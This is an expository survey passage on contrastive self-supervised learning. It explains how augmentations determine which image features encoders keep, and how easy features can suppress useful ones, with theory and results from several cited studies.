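Which image properties end up in the representation depends largely on how the two views in a positive pair differ. Alignment and uniformity do not specify these properties. Zaliaduonis and colleagues distinguish two accounts of what the encoder learns. On the invariance account, it keeps what the two views share and drops what augmentation changes. On the recovery account, it reconstructs the factors that generated the image, including those that differ between the views.

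Suppose an object's shape, colour and position determine every image. The augmentations are colour jitter, which randomly changes the colour, and shifted crops, which move the object. A photograph of a red tomato might then yield a green tomato on the left and an orange one on the right. Only the shape is the same in both. If the invariance account is right, the encoder learns shape and ignores colour. Ignoring colour helps a classifier name the tomato, because tomatoes come in several colours, but hurts a classifier that has to judge whether the tomato is ripe.

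### What the two views share

The invariance account has a mathematical form, which von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, derived from a model of how images arise. A function $f$ generates each image from two groups of factors, $x = f(c, s)$. Augmentation replaces $s$ with a new value $\tilde{s}$ and leaves $c$ alone, so the second view is $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$. They call $c$ the content and $s$ the style. The encoder $g$ minimises

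$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|^{2} - H(g(x))$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the representations, which is highest when they are evenly spread. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this form as the number of negatives grows.

By the theorem, any smooth encoder with the lowest possible loss satisfies $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$, so the representation contains all the information about content and none of the information that only style carries. If the encoder's output depended on style, the two views would sometimes get different vectors, which would raise the first term of the loss. An encoder that omitted some of the content could not spread its outputs as evenly as possible, which would raise the second term.

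The proof assumes that the function $f$ is smooth and invertible and that every combination of factor values is possible. Each style factor must have some chance of changing, and the changes must cover a whole range of nearby values. The encoder must have exactly as many output dimensions as there are content factors. The proof allows content and style to be correlated. In a simulation with five content factors and five style factors, the representation explained all the variance in content and 7% of the variance in style. When style partly depended on content, the representation explained 80% of the variance in style, because content predicted much of the style.

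"Content" here means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, whether or not it is useful. To see what common augmentations preserve, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions and colours. They trained encoders on them and tried to predict each factor from the representations. The table gives accuracy for the object's class, where guessing would score 0.14, and the share of variance explained ($R^2$) for the other factors.

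| Augmentation | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Colour distortion removed most of the colour information, and cropping removed most of the position information. But these results do not fit the theorem exactly. No augmentation changed the object's class, so the features should always have kept it, yet class was hard to recover when cropping was the only augmentation. The encoder had apparently matched the views by a shortcut such as the background hue. With both augmentations, position was still fairly easy to predict, although cropping had changed it.

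Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest reasons for the mismatch. Real augmentations change several factors at once, and they can produce images that no setting of the factors would generate. The number of output dimensions probably matters too. In their simulations, an encoder with more dimensions than content factors used the spare dimensions to encode style, because this raised the entropy. A ResNet-50's representation has 2,048 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for properties that augmentation changes.

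### How much the views should share

If augmentation determines what the encoder keeps, the best augmentation depends on the task. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, turn this into a rule that they call the InfoMin principle. It uses mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reveals about $b$. For images $x$ with labels $y$, the best views $v_1$ and $v_2$ solve

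$$\min\, I(v_1;v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1;y) = I(v_2;y) = I(x;y)$$

The two views should share as little information as possible, while each still contains as much information about the label as the original image. If they share less, the encoder loses information that the task needs, and if they share more, it also keeps irrelevant details, which can make a classifier generalise worse. The proof of this assumes an encoder that keeps everything the views share and nothing else.

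Colour jitter brings the views closer to this optimum when the task is naming tomatoes, but it violates the constraint when the task is judging ripeness, because a randomly coloured view contains no information about the original colour.

Tian and colleagues tested the principle by taking two 64-by-64-pixel patches from the same photograph and varying the distance between them. As the patches moved apart, they shared less information, and accuracy on two image datasets rose and then fell, peaking at an offset of 128 pixels in each direction.

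They also built videos of a handwritten digit moving over a photograph, and chose which properties the two views shared. When the views shared only the digit, a linear probe misclassified 16.8% of the digits and 88.6% of the backgrounds, the latter close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes. When they shared only the background, the error rates were 88.6% for digits and 51.7% for backgrounds. The encoder did not always learn a shared property. When the views shared both the digit and the background, the probe misclassified 88.2% of the digits.

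The InfoMin principle is hard to apply without labels. Tian and colleagues trained a network to transform an image's colour channels and split them into two views with little shared information. Views from the ordinary red, green and blue channels gave 81.5% accuracy on STL-10. Views learned without labels gave 82.4%, with large differences between runs. When 5,000 labelled images also guided the choice of views, accuracy rose to 86.0%.

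### Recovering the factors behind an image

The recovery account makes a different assumption about positive pairs. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, let every factor change between the two views, with small changes more likely than large ones. An image comes from a latent vector $z$, which lists the values of its factors, through a function that never maps two latent vectors to the same image. The latent vectors are spread uniformly over a sphere. Given an anchor $z$, the positive $\tilde{z}$ has probability density

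$$p(\tilde{z}\,|\,z) \propto e^{\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde{z}}$$

where a larger $\kappa$ keeps positives closer to the anchor. This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a rough equivalent of a Gaussian on a sphere. Its density is above zero everywhere, so a positive can land anywhere on the sphere, although distant points are unlikely.

Let $h(z)$ be the representation of the image that $z$ generates. With infinitely many negatives, InfoNCE equals, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of positives and the encoder's implied distribution, which is proportional to $e^{h(z)\cdot h(\tilde{z})/\tau}$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match. At this minimum, $h(z)\cdot h(\tilde{z})$ is proportional to $z\cdot\tilde{z}$ for every pair. Apart from a change of scale, only rotations and reflections preserve all these products, so the encoder recovers the latent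 vectors in a rotated or reflected coordinate system, and a linear probe can extract any factor.

In simulations with ten-dimensional latent vectors that met these assumptions, a linear regression on the representation explained 99.4% of the variance in the latent vectors. Zimmermann and colleagues then tried distributions of latent vectors and positives that didn't match the assumptions, and the figure stayed above 98%. Recovery failed when the images as a whole were more tightly clustered than the positives around each anchor, because positives then looked no different from negatives. However, even the mismatched distributions let every factor change between views, while ordinary augmentations leave some factors unchanged.

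### The diversity condition

Zaliaduonis and colleagues state what recovery requires as a diversity condition. For almost every anchor $z$ and every region $A$ of latent space,

$$P(\tilde{z}\in A\,|\,z) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(z'\in A) = 0$$

where $z'$ is the latent vector of a random image. In other words, any region that contains images must be reachable from every anchor by the sampling of positives. The von Mises–Fisher distribution meets this condition because it reaches the whole sphere.

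The tomato example violates the diversity condition because jitter and cropping can give the tomato any colour and position but never turn it into a banana. An augmentation that met the condition would sometimes have to change the shape as well. Some positive pairs would then show different classes, which would make the views worse for naming objects. Good augmentations for classification therefore tend to violate the condition by design.

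The violation changes which encoder has the lowest loss. Split each latent vector into a fixed part $u$ (shape) and a varying part $v$ (colour and position), and consider an encoder that shrinks the varying part by a factor $\lambda$ before scaling the vector back to length 1. The two views share $u$, and their varying parts have equal length, so their similarity is

$$\frac{\|u\|^{2} + \lambda^{2}\, v\cdot\tilde{v}}{\|u\|^{2} + \lambda^{2}\|v\|^{2}}$$

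If $\|u\|^2$ and $\|v\|^2$ are both 0.5 and $v\cdot\tilde{v}$ is 0.3, the similarity is 0.80 for the faithful encoder ($\lambda = 1$) and about 0.82 for $\lambda = 0.9$. Shrinking $v$ also makes the representations less evenly spread, but for a slight shrinkage this effect is negligible next to the gain in alignment, because the uniformity term has zero slope at $\lambda = 1$. Some distorted encoder therefore always has a lower loss than every faithful one, and a larger network or more data cannot change this.

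As a correction, Zaliaduonis and colleagues propose drawing negatives only from images with the same fixed factors as the anchor, so a tomato would be compared only with other tomatoes. Sharing a shape then no longer distinguishes the positive from the negatives, and the faithful encoders reach the lowest possible loss. Other encoders can reach it too, because tomatoes are never compared with bananas. An encoder could, for example, represent colour along one direction for tomatoes and another for bananas. The correction also requires knowing which factors are fixed, so Zaliaduonis and colleagues treat it mainly as a theoretical tool. In practice, other augmented copies of the anchor can stand in for these negatives.

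They tested the theory with points on a three-dimensional sphere, using five different functions to turn the points into observations. The table shows how much of the variance in the original points a linear regression could explain.

| Positive pairs | Network | Loss | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factors vary | Generic | InfoNCE | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| One factor fixed | Generic | InfoNCE | 0.05 to 0.25 for four functions, 0.72 for the fifth |
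| One factor fixed | Generic | Corrected | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One factor fixed | Built to invert the function | InfoNCE | 0.88 to 1.00 |

The low scores in the second row are roughly what we would expect from the invariance account. If the encoder keeps mainly the fixed factor and represents it nonlinearly, a linear regression will explain little of the variance. The last row shows that a suitable architecture can make up for the missing variation, but nobody knows how to build a network that inverts the process that generates real photographs.

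Zaliaduonis and colleagues compared three networks on CIFAR-10, each with about 11 million parameters: a convolutional ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a plain multilayer perceptron, whose architecture does not encode how pixels are arranged. They trained each with all the usual augmentations, with crops only, and with everything except crops. The ResNet was the most accurate in every case and the perceptron the least. The gap between them was moderate with all the augmentations and substantially larger without crops.

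This fits the idea that architecture matters more when the views vary less. But it is weak evidence for the recovery account, because the true factors behind CIFAR-10 images are unknown and the experiment measured only classification accuracy. Also, none of the three sets of augmentations changes one kind of object into another, such as a frog into a ship, so all of them violate the condition to some degree.

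### Invariances in trained encoders

Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, measured the invariances of ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with an updated version of MoCo. One encoder used the default augmentations, one used only the spatial ones (crops and flips), and one used only those that change appearance (colour jitter, greyscale and blur). Ericsson and colleagues then altered images and computed the cosine similarity between the representations before and after each change. A value of 1 means the encoder is fully invariant to the change. The last two rows come from real photographs taken under different conditions.

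| Change | Default | Spatial | Appearance | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Rotation | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Random crop | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Viewpoint (objects) | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Colour of light (textures) | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Training with an augmentation made the encoder less sensitive to that change and to related changes in the real world. The trade-off was that the spatial encoder was more sensitive to colour than the supervised one, and the appearance encoder was more sensitive to rotation. The default encoder mostly fell between the two. The low values for cropping are surprising, since two of the encoders had trained on random crops. They suggest that an encoder can learn to match two crops without giving them nearly the same representation.

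Encoders trained with default or spatial augmentations were better at recognising objects, while those trained with appearance augmentations were better at estimating pose, which depends on spatial detail. Combining the features of the specialised encoders gave good results on both tasks.

Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, found that MoCo and a similar method, PIRL, produced encoders that could handle partly hidden objects, as expected from cropping. But the encoders did not become invariant to viewpoint or to differences between members of a category, neither of which varies between crops of one photograph. Training on video, where objects turn and move, improved invariance to viewpoint.

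### Keeping several invariances apart

An encoder can also learn an invariance while keeping the information that the invariance would normally remove. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) does this with LooC, which gives a shared encoder several projection heads. One head learns to ignore every augmentation, and each of the others learns to ignore all but one. For the colour head, the positive has the same colour jitter as the anchor but a different rotation, and copies of the same image with different jitter count as negatives. The head can distinguish the positive from these negatives only by colour, so the shared encoder has to keep colour information.

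Xiao and colleagues measured how well features preserve image orientation by training a linear probe to predict which of four rotations had been applied to images from 100 ImageNet classes. Ordinary MoCo features gave 61.1% accuracy. Adding rotation to MoCo's augmentations cut this to 43.3%, while LooC with rotation reached 65.2%. Object classification accuracy varied much less: 81.0% for ordinary MoCo, 79.4% for MoCo with rotation, and 80.2% for LooC with rotation.

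The largest improvement was on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species. The version that combines the features of all the heads scored 46.1%, compared with 36.2% for MoCo. Much of this gain came from extra augmentations and heads. When Xiao and colleagues gave MoCo several heads and trained both methods with the same three augmentations, MoCo scored 43.4% and their method scored 45.9%.

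The effects on robustness depended on the type of shift. Compared with MoCo, LooC with rotation raised accuracy on 13 ObjectNet classes from 29.2% to 34.2% but lowered it on corrupted images from 48.2% to 42.7%. LooC with random changes of texture scored 30.1% on the ObjectNet classes and 51.3% on corrupted images. Preserving a property also lets a later classifier rely on it, even where it is unreliable. When a classifier received texture-dependent features in addition to the fully invariant ones, its accuracy rose from 78.5% to 80.3% on ordinary images but fell from 48.0% to 44.1% on corrupted ones.

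### Augmentations as feature dropout

In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) doubt that invariance is the main purpose of augmentation. They point out that colour jitter is common even though many tasks need colour. If researchers wanted full invariance to colour, they could convert every image to greyscale, but they rarely do. Full invariance to brightness would be harmful, because repeated brightness shifts can turn any image completely black, so the encoder would have to give all images the same representation.

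They propose instead that augmentation works by hiding a feature some of the time. When colour is unreliable, the encoder has to learn other ways of matching views, but it can still learn colour from the pairs that preserve it.

To test this, they placed shapes, digits or letters over CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR. They compared SimCLR's standard augmentations with a viewmaker, a second network that learns to make the contrastive task as hard as possible by altering the images, within a limit on the total change. The viewmaker often scribbled over the added symbols, making them unrecognisable in some views but leaving them legible in others. They then trained linear probes to identify both the original object and the symbol.

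| Added symbol | Object, standard | Object, viewmaker | Symbol, standard | Symbol, viewmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 84.5% | – | – |
| Shape | 76.0% | 79.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Digit | 58.8% | 69.3% | 86.7% | 94.3% |
| Letter | 74.8% | 71.9% | 94.1% | 96.9% |

With digits, the viewmaker improved accuracy on both tasks, although it regularly destroyed the information that one of them needed. Letters were a partial exception, because object recognition got worse. The standard augmentations did slightly better on images without symbols, so the viewmaker's views were not better in general.

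Tamkin and colleagues also proved a related result for a linear encoder. Adding noise to a feature lowers its correlation between the two views. If the encoder has partly learned one feature, adding noise to that feature makes the next step of gradient descent improve the features that are still poorly learned by a larger amount. The theorem requires small weights and does not directly cover deep networks, and the experiments used artificial combinations of features.

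Measurements of ordinary encoders also suggest that augmentation weakens features more often than it erases them. In Xiao and colleagues' test, MoCo trained with rotation could still identify the orientation of 43.3% of images, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The content-style theorem assumes that the encoder has no spare dimensions and reaches the lowest possible loss, and practical encoders meet neither condition. A probe for ripeness would therefore probably do worse on an encoder trained with colour jitter than on one trained without it, but still better than chance.

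## When an easy feature crowds out a useful one

Two views of a photograph usually share many features, but an encoder may learn only some of them, as happened with Tian and colleagues' videos of digits moving over photographs. Feature suppression occurs when an encoder fails to learn a useful feature because an easier one already solves the contrastive task.

### What counts as suppression

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, give an exact definition. They assume that each image comes from $n$ independent features $z^1, \dots, z^n$, and that no two combinations of features produce the same image. Fixing the value of feature $j$ and letting the others vary gives a distribution of representations, $\mu(\cdot\,|\,z^j)$. The encoder suppresses feature $j$ if

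$$\mu(\cdot\,|\,z^j) = \mu(\cdot\,|\,\bar{z}^j)$$

for every pair of values $z^j$ and $\bar{z}^j$. It distinguishes the feature if the distributions for different values never overlap.

If an encoder suppresses colour, for example, it produces the same distribution of representations for red objects and green objects, so no classifier can recover colour from them. Most trained encoders fall between this extreme and complete separation, with distributions that differ but overlap.

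Experiments usually rely on linear probes, which test for a weaker kind of suppression than losing information about a feature. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, define suppression as any error that remains after the best linear readout of a chosen feature. Under this definition, an encoder can suppress a feature while keeping all the information about it in a nonlinear form. Comparing the probe's accuracy on trained and untrained networks helps show what training contributed, because even random filters preserve some information about an image.

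A classifier can also fail to use a feature that its representation contains. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes containing two coloured objects. CLIP picked the correct caption over one with the colours swapped 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a linear probe on the image vectors alone identified the colour of a given object 96% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing. The image vectors contained the information, but the comparison with the text vectors did not make use of it. Applying a linear map to the text vectors improved the matching. A poor zero-shot score alone therefore does not establish suppression.

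### Three tests with competing features

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen and colleagues built three datasets in which they could control how strongly two features competed.

In DigitOnImageNet, a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset is copied onto nine places in each ImageNet photograph before augmentation. If there are only a few distinct digit images, many photographs carry the same one, so it does little to identify the photograph a view came from. As the number of distinct digit images grew, SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy on digits rose and its accuracy on ImageNet classes fell sharply. The batch size and the depth of the projection head made almost no difference. The digits had little effect on a supervised ResNet-50 trained on the same images.

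MultiDigits images contain two digits on a blank canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranges from 20 to 80. The table shows a linear probe's accuracy on the small digit.

| Width of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 16.6% |
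| 60 | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 80 | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, the largest neighbour reduced SimCLR's accuracy almost to that of an untrained network. The lower temperature delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Accuracy on the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout. SimCLR's accuracy also stayed at 98% or higher when the canvas held up to eight digits of equal size, so the number of objects did not cause the decline.

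RandBit gives each RGB image extra channels that hold a random integer in binary, repeated at every pixel. Augmentation changes only the colour channels, so both views have the same integer. A few bits were enough to ruin the features that SimCLR learned from MNIST. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the colour channels completely, and ImageNet gave similar results. Other contrastive losses, larger batches and a MoCo-style queue did not solve the problem. In a preliminary test, BYOL, a method without negatives, had the same weakness.

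### Why a few bits are enough

Once the encoder reads the integer, the loss can fall only a little further. Suppose an anchor has 1,023 negatives and the integer has 10 bits. An encoder that learns nothing gives all 1,024 candidates the same similarity, so its loss is $\log 1024$, or 6.93 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). An encoder that reads only the integer can rule out every negative whose integer differs from the anchor's. Each negative has a 1 in 1,024 chance of sharing the anchor's integer, so on average about one negative remains.

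If $K$ negatives share the anchor's integer, an encoder that uses only the bits cannot tell the positive from those $K$, so its lowest possible loss is $\log(1+K)$. With $b$ bits, $K$ approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $1023/2^b$. Averaging $\log(1+K)$ over that distribution gives the lowest average loss such an encoder can reach.

| Shared bits | Average number of matching negatives | Ideal loss from the bits alone | Anchors with a matching negative |
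|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 6.93 | 100% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 63% |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3% |

At 10 bits, the integer accounts for 6.36 of the 6.93 nats, so the photograph can lower the loss by at most another 0.57 nats. At 15 bits, the photograph cannot lower the loss any further for 97% of anchors.

Each extra bit halves the number of matching negatives, so the batch has to double to compensate. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained encoders only to spread out random integers, and estimated that 30 bits would need a batch of more than a billion images. Consistent with this, they write on their project page that the encoder quickly learns the added bits during training and then stops improving.

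The bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short vector and learns to rebuild the image from it. This is probably because a random integer does not help rebuild the image. Several remedies for suppression use the same idea.

### Why the loss allows suppression

Robinson and colleagues prove that an encoder can suppress a feature and still reach the lowest possible loss. Their first proposition assumes that there are infinitely many negatives, that each feature is uniformly distributed on a sphere with the same number of dimensions as the representation, and that different images never produce the same view. Under these assumptions, for any feature $j$, one encoder that suppresses $j$ and another that distinguishes it both reach the minimum loss.

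The proof constructs an encoder $f_k$ that outputs only feature $k$, so $f_k(x) = z^k$. Two views of an image get the same vector, which makes alignment perfect. The vectors cover the sphere evenly because $z^k$ does, so uniformity is also perfect and no encoder can have a lower loss. But $f_k$ suppresses all the other features, since they are independent of $z^k$. The loss is therefore minimised both by an encoder that distinguishes feature $j$ ($k = j$) and by encoders that suppress it ($k \neq j$).

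This result is compatible with von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem that the best encoder keeps everything the views share, because the two proofs make different assumptions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' encoder has only as many output dimensions as there are shared factors, while in Robinson and colleagues' proof a single feature can fill the whole representation. The latter assumption is strong, because ten possible colours give only ten points, which cannot cover a sphere, so colour alone would not reach the minimum. However, RandBit shows that a simple feature can come close when the number of negatives is limited.

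A larger representation may not help in practice. Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, take the best low-dimensional representation, which has to leave out some information, and append zeros to every vector. The zeros don't change the similarities, so the loss stays the same, and they prove that the gradient is still zero. If the original is a well-defined minimum, the padded version is either a local minimum or a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions. Its loss can also be very close to the best possible, because adding dimensions beyond about 200 hardly lowers the optimal loss.

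Gradient descent can usually escape a saddle point, so the proof does not show that training gets stuck there. Li and colleagues also tested SimCLR on digits over background objects, as in Tian and colleagues' videos. Its digit accuracy was 16.0% with 512 dimensions and 15.8% with 1,024.

Robinson and colleagues' second proposition concerns the choice of negatives. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives in each comparison have the same values for a set of features $S$, any encoder that minimises the loss suppresses $S$. For example, if every comparison involves only images of one colour, the encoder minimises the loss by spreading the red images over the whole sphere and doing the same with the green ones. Red and green images then have the same distribution, which is the definition of suppression.

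Negatives that resemble the anchor in the features an encoder already uses should therefore push the encoder to learn other features. But if training focuses too heavily on these negatives, the encoder can lose the features it started with.

### Trading one feature for another

Robinson and colleagues tested this prediction on Trifeature, a set of 100,000 computer-generated images. Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, with every combination equally common. They trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR, leaving out the augmentations that change colour.

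One study made the contrastive task harder in two ways, by lowering the temperature and by sampling more negatives that resembled the anchor. When the task was easy, linear probes recovered colour well but shape and texture poorly. When it was harder, shape and texture improved but colour got worse. Colour is an easy feature in the sense that a probe can read it even from an untrained network. A similar trade-off appeared with MNIST digits placed over STL-10 photographs. If the task was too easy, object accuracy was lower after training than before.

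A lower temperature does not always help. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, also trained SimCLR on Trifeature. Accuracy on shape rose from 44% at a temperature of 0.5 to 81% at 0.25, then fell to 66% at 0.1.

Robinson and colleagues also compared the contrastive loss with probe accuracy across 33 Trifeature encoders. Encoders with a lower loss tended to have higher probe accuracy for colour but lower accuracy for shape and texture. Across seven encoders trained on the digit-and-photograph images, a lower loss was associated with better digit recognition and worse object recognition.

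This extends the earlier finding that success at the contrastive task is a poor guide to a representation's quality, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Robinson and colleagues measured every encoder's loss at a temperature of 0.5, although the encoders had been trained with different temperatures and negatives. Those trained at 0.5 had been trained on the task being measured, and they were also the most likely to depend on colour. The correlation across encoders therefore does not mean that shape accuracy falls as the loss falls within a single training run.

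### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues propose implicit feature modification to avoid the trade-off. The method alters the vectors to make them harder to tell apart along the directions the encoder currently uses, and trains on both the original and the altered vectors.

Let $v$ be the anchor's vector, with length 1. An adversary may move the vector of each negative, $v_k^-$, and that of the positive, $v^+$, by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$, and tries to make the loss as large as possible. The loss rises with the similarity of each negative, so the adversary moves each negative directly towards the anchor:

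$$v\cdot(v_k^- + \varepsilon v) = v\cdot v_k^- + \varepsilon$$

It moves the positive directly away, which lowers that similarity by $\varepsilon$. Substituting these values into InfoNCE gives

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon = -\log\frac{\exp((s_+-\varepsilon)/\tau)}{\exp((s_+-\varepsilon)/\tau)+\sum_k \exp((s_k+\varepsilon)/\tau)}$$

The procedure therefore amounts to shifting the logits, which are the similarities divided by the temperature $\tau$. The positive's logit falls by $\varepsilon/\tau$ and each negative's rises by the same amount. The encoder trains on the average of the resulting loss and the ordinary one, which requires no extra computation.

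In the earlier example with one positive, two negatives and a temperature of 0.1, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 changes the exponents from 8, 5 and 1 to 7, 6 and 2. The probability of the positive falls from 95% to 73% and the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.32, so the encoder can learn more from a pair it had almost solved.

The shift makes each negative count $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times as much as before, or about 7.4 times in this example, as can be seen by dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the positive's term. In RandBit, having 7.4 times as many negatives would offset fewer than three extra bits. The method should therefore help when an easy feature nearly solves the task, but not when that feature solves it completely.

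The results broadly fit this. On Trifeature, the method improved colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On digits over STL-10 photographs, it improved object recognition only slightly. Gains on ordinary image datasets were also small:

| Dataset | MoCo-v2 | With implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 80.4% | 81.1% |
| STL-10 | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 92.4% |
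| CIFAR-100 | 69.0% | 70.3% |

On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the three settings of $\varepsilon$ gave gains of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 points. The standard deviation for ordinary MoCo-v2 over five runs was 0.11 points, so the largest gain is probably real. On lung scans, the method raised the share of variance explained in one measure of breathing capacity from 0.566 to 0.615. Robinson and colleagues note that the method does not suit pixel-level shortcuts, because it changes representations rather than images.

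### Reconstruction and training in stages

Li and colleagues add inpainting to contrastive learning. They hide patches of an image, and a decoder restores the whole image from the encoder's output. If the encoder ignores a digit, the decoder cannot restore its pixels, so the reconstruction error stays high even when the contrastive loss is low. They train first on inpainting alone, then on both losses. On images of digits over background objects, SimCLR reached 14.9% accuracy for digits and 47.3% for backgrounds. Adding inpainting raised digit accuracy to 88.3%, with background accuracy at 46.5%.

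Zhang and colleagues instead use several encoders. They train the first with the ordinary loss, then cluster the images by their representations. They train the second using negatives only from the anchor's own cluster. If the first encoder had sorted the images by colour, the second would need shape or texture to distinguish images of the same colour. The process can then repeat with further encoders. The method applies the reasoning of Robinson and colleagues' second proposition, which also implies that later encoders may lose the first feature. Zhang and colleagues therefore join the representations from all the encoders into one vector.

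They compared their method with three others, including the feature dropout of Tamkin and colleagues. Each CIFAR-MNIST image combines a CIFAR-10 photograph with an unrelated MNIST digit in an extra channel. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The table gives linear-probe accuracy.

| Feature | SimCLR | Implicit feature modification | Feature dropout | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
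| Shape (Trifeature) | 81% | 99% | 75% | 100% |
| Colour (Trifeature) | 100% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Photograph (CIFAR-MNIST) | 29% | 11% | 78% | 87% |
| Digit (CIFAR-MNIST) | 98% | 99% | 86% | 99% |
| Smiling (CelebA) | 75% | 70% | 89% | 79% |
| Gender (CelebA) | 94% | 93% | 94% | 95% |

Implicit feature modification nearly solved Trifeature but did no better than guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. Feature dropout recovered most of the information about the photographs but lost some of the easy features. Training in stages did well on both. However, its gains were much smaller on real faces than on the artificial combinations, and feature dropout was better at detecting smiles.

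The staged method needs more computation, since it trains three encoders and produces a vector three times as long. It also depends on the clustering. With only two clusters per stage, the encoder did not switch from digits to photographs until the fifth stage after the first. The number of possible clusters multiplies at each stage, so small datasets soon run out of images to use as negatives.

Wu and colleagues change the loss itself. They treat the two views of each image as a small class and maximise

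$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W^{-1}\Sigma_B\big)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ measures how much the views of one image differ and $\Sigma_B$ measures how much the average representations of different images differ. A faint feature can score as highly as a strong one if it changes proportionally less between views. The score would be infinite for a feature that never changes, and their method uses a regularised version. They trained encoders on images of white blood cells and used them to diagnose a rare leukaemia, with better results than other self-supervised methods. The held-out group had only 24 patients, however. Other researchers have tried changing the embedding size or adding noise to the augmentations.

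### Shortcuts in caption matching

Image-text training can have the same problem when a few words are enough to match each caption to its image. If a batch contains one picture of a kitten and one of a dog, for example, the encoders can match their captions using the words "kitten" and "dog" and ignore the rest. In *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval*, Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke (2022) expected this to be common in small-scale training, where each caption has few negatives.

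They tried to preserve more of each caption by adding a decoder. One version reconstructed the caption's words, and another, called latent target decoding, reconstructed a vector that a separate, pretrained sentence encoder had computed from the caption. They applied latent target decoding either as an added loss or as a constraint that stops affecting training once the reconstruction is good enough. The table shows how often the top-ranked caption was correct for an image, on two datasets of captioned photographs.

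| Training | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 47.4% | 33.7% |
| Rebuilding the words, added loss | 45.7% | 32.7% |
| Rebuilding the sentence vector, added loss | 46.1% | 34.2% |
| Rebuilding the sentence vector, constraint | 49.6% | 36.0% |

Reconstructing the caption's words did not help, probably because a good decoder can predict much of a sentence from the preceding words without using the caption's representation. The contrastive loss was nearly the same throughout training with and without latent target decoding, although retrieval accuracy differed. This is clearer evidence than the correlation on Trifeature that the loss does not determine which features an encoder learns. But better retrieval is only indirect evidence of less feature suppression, because no probe tested for particular features.

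Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They added matching, meaningless identifiers to each image and its captions, as a counterpart to the random bits in RandBit, then fine-tuned CLIP and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Both models learned to rely mainly on the identifiers, so CLIP's original large-scale training was not enough to protect it from a new shortcut during fine-tuning. Latent target decoding and implicit feature modification improved retrieval, but neither restored it to the level of models trained without identifiers.

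Captions can also make a model lose information when there is no shortcut. Bleeker and colleagues describe a photograph with two captions, one mentioning boats and a red car, the other boats and a car on a street. One image vector cannot perfectly match two different caption vectors. The alignment term therefore favours keeping only what the captions share, and the image vector may lose the car's colour and the street.

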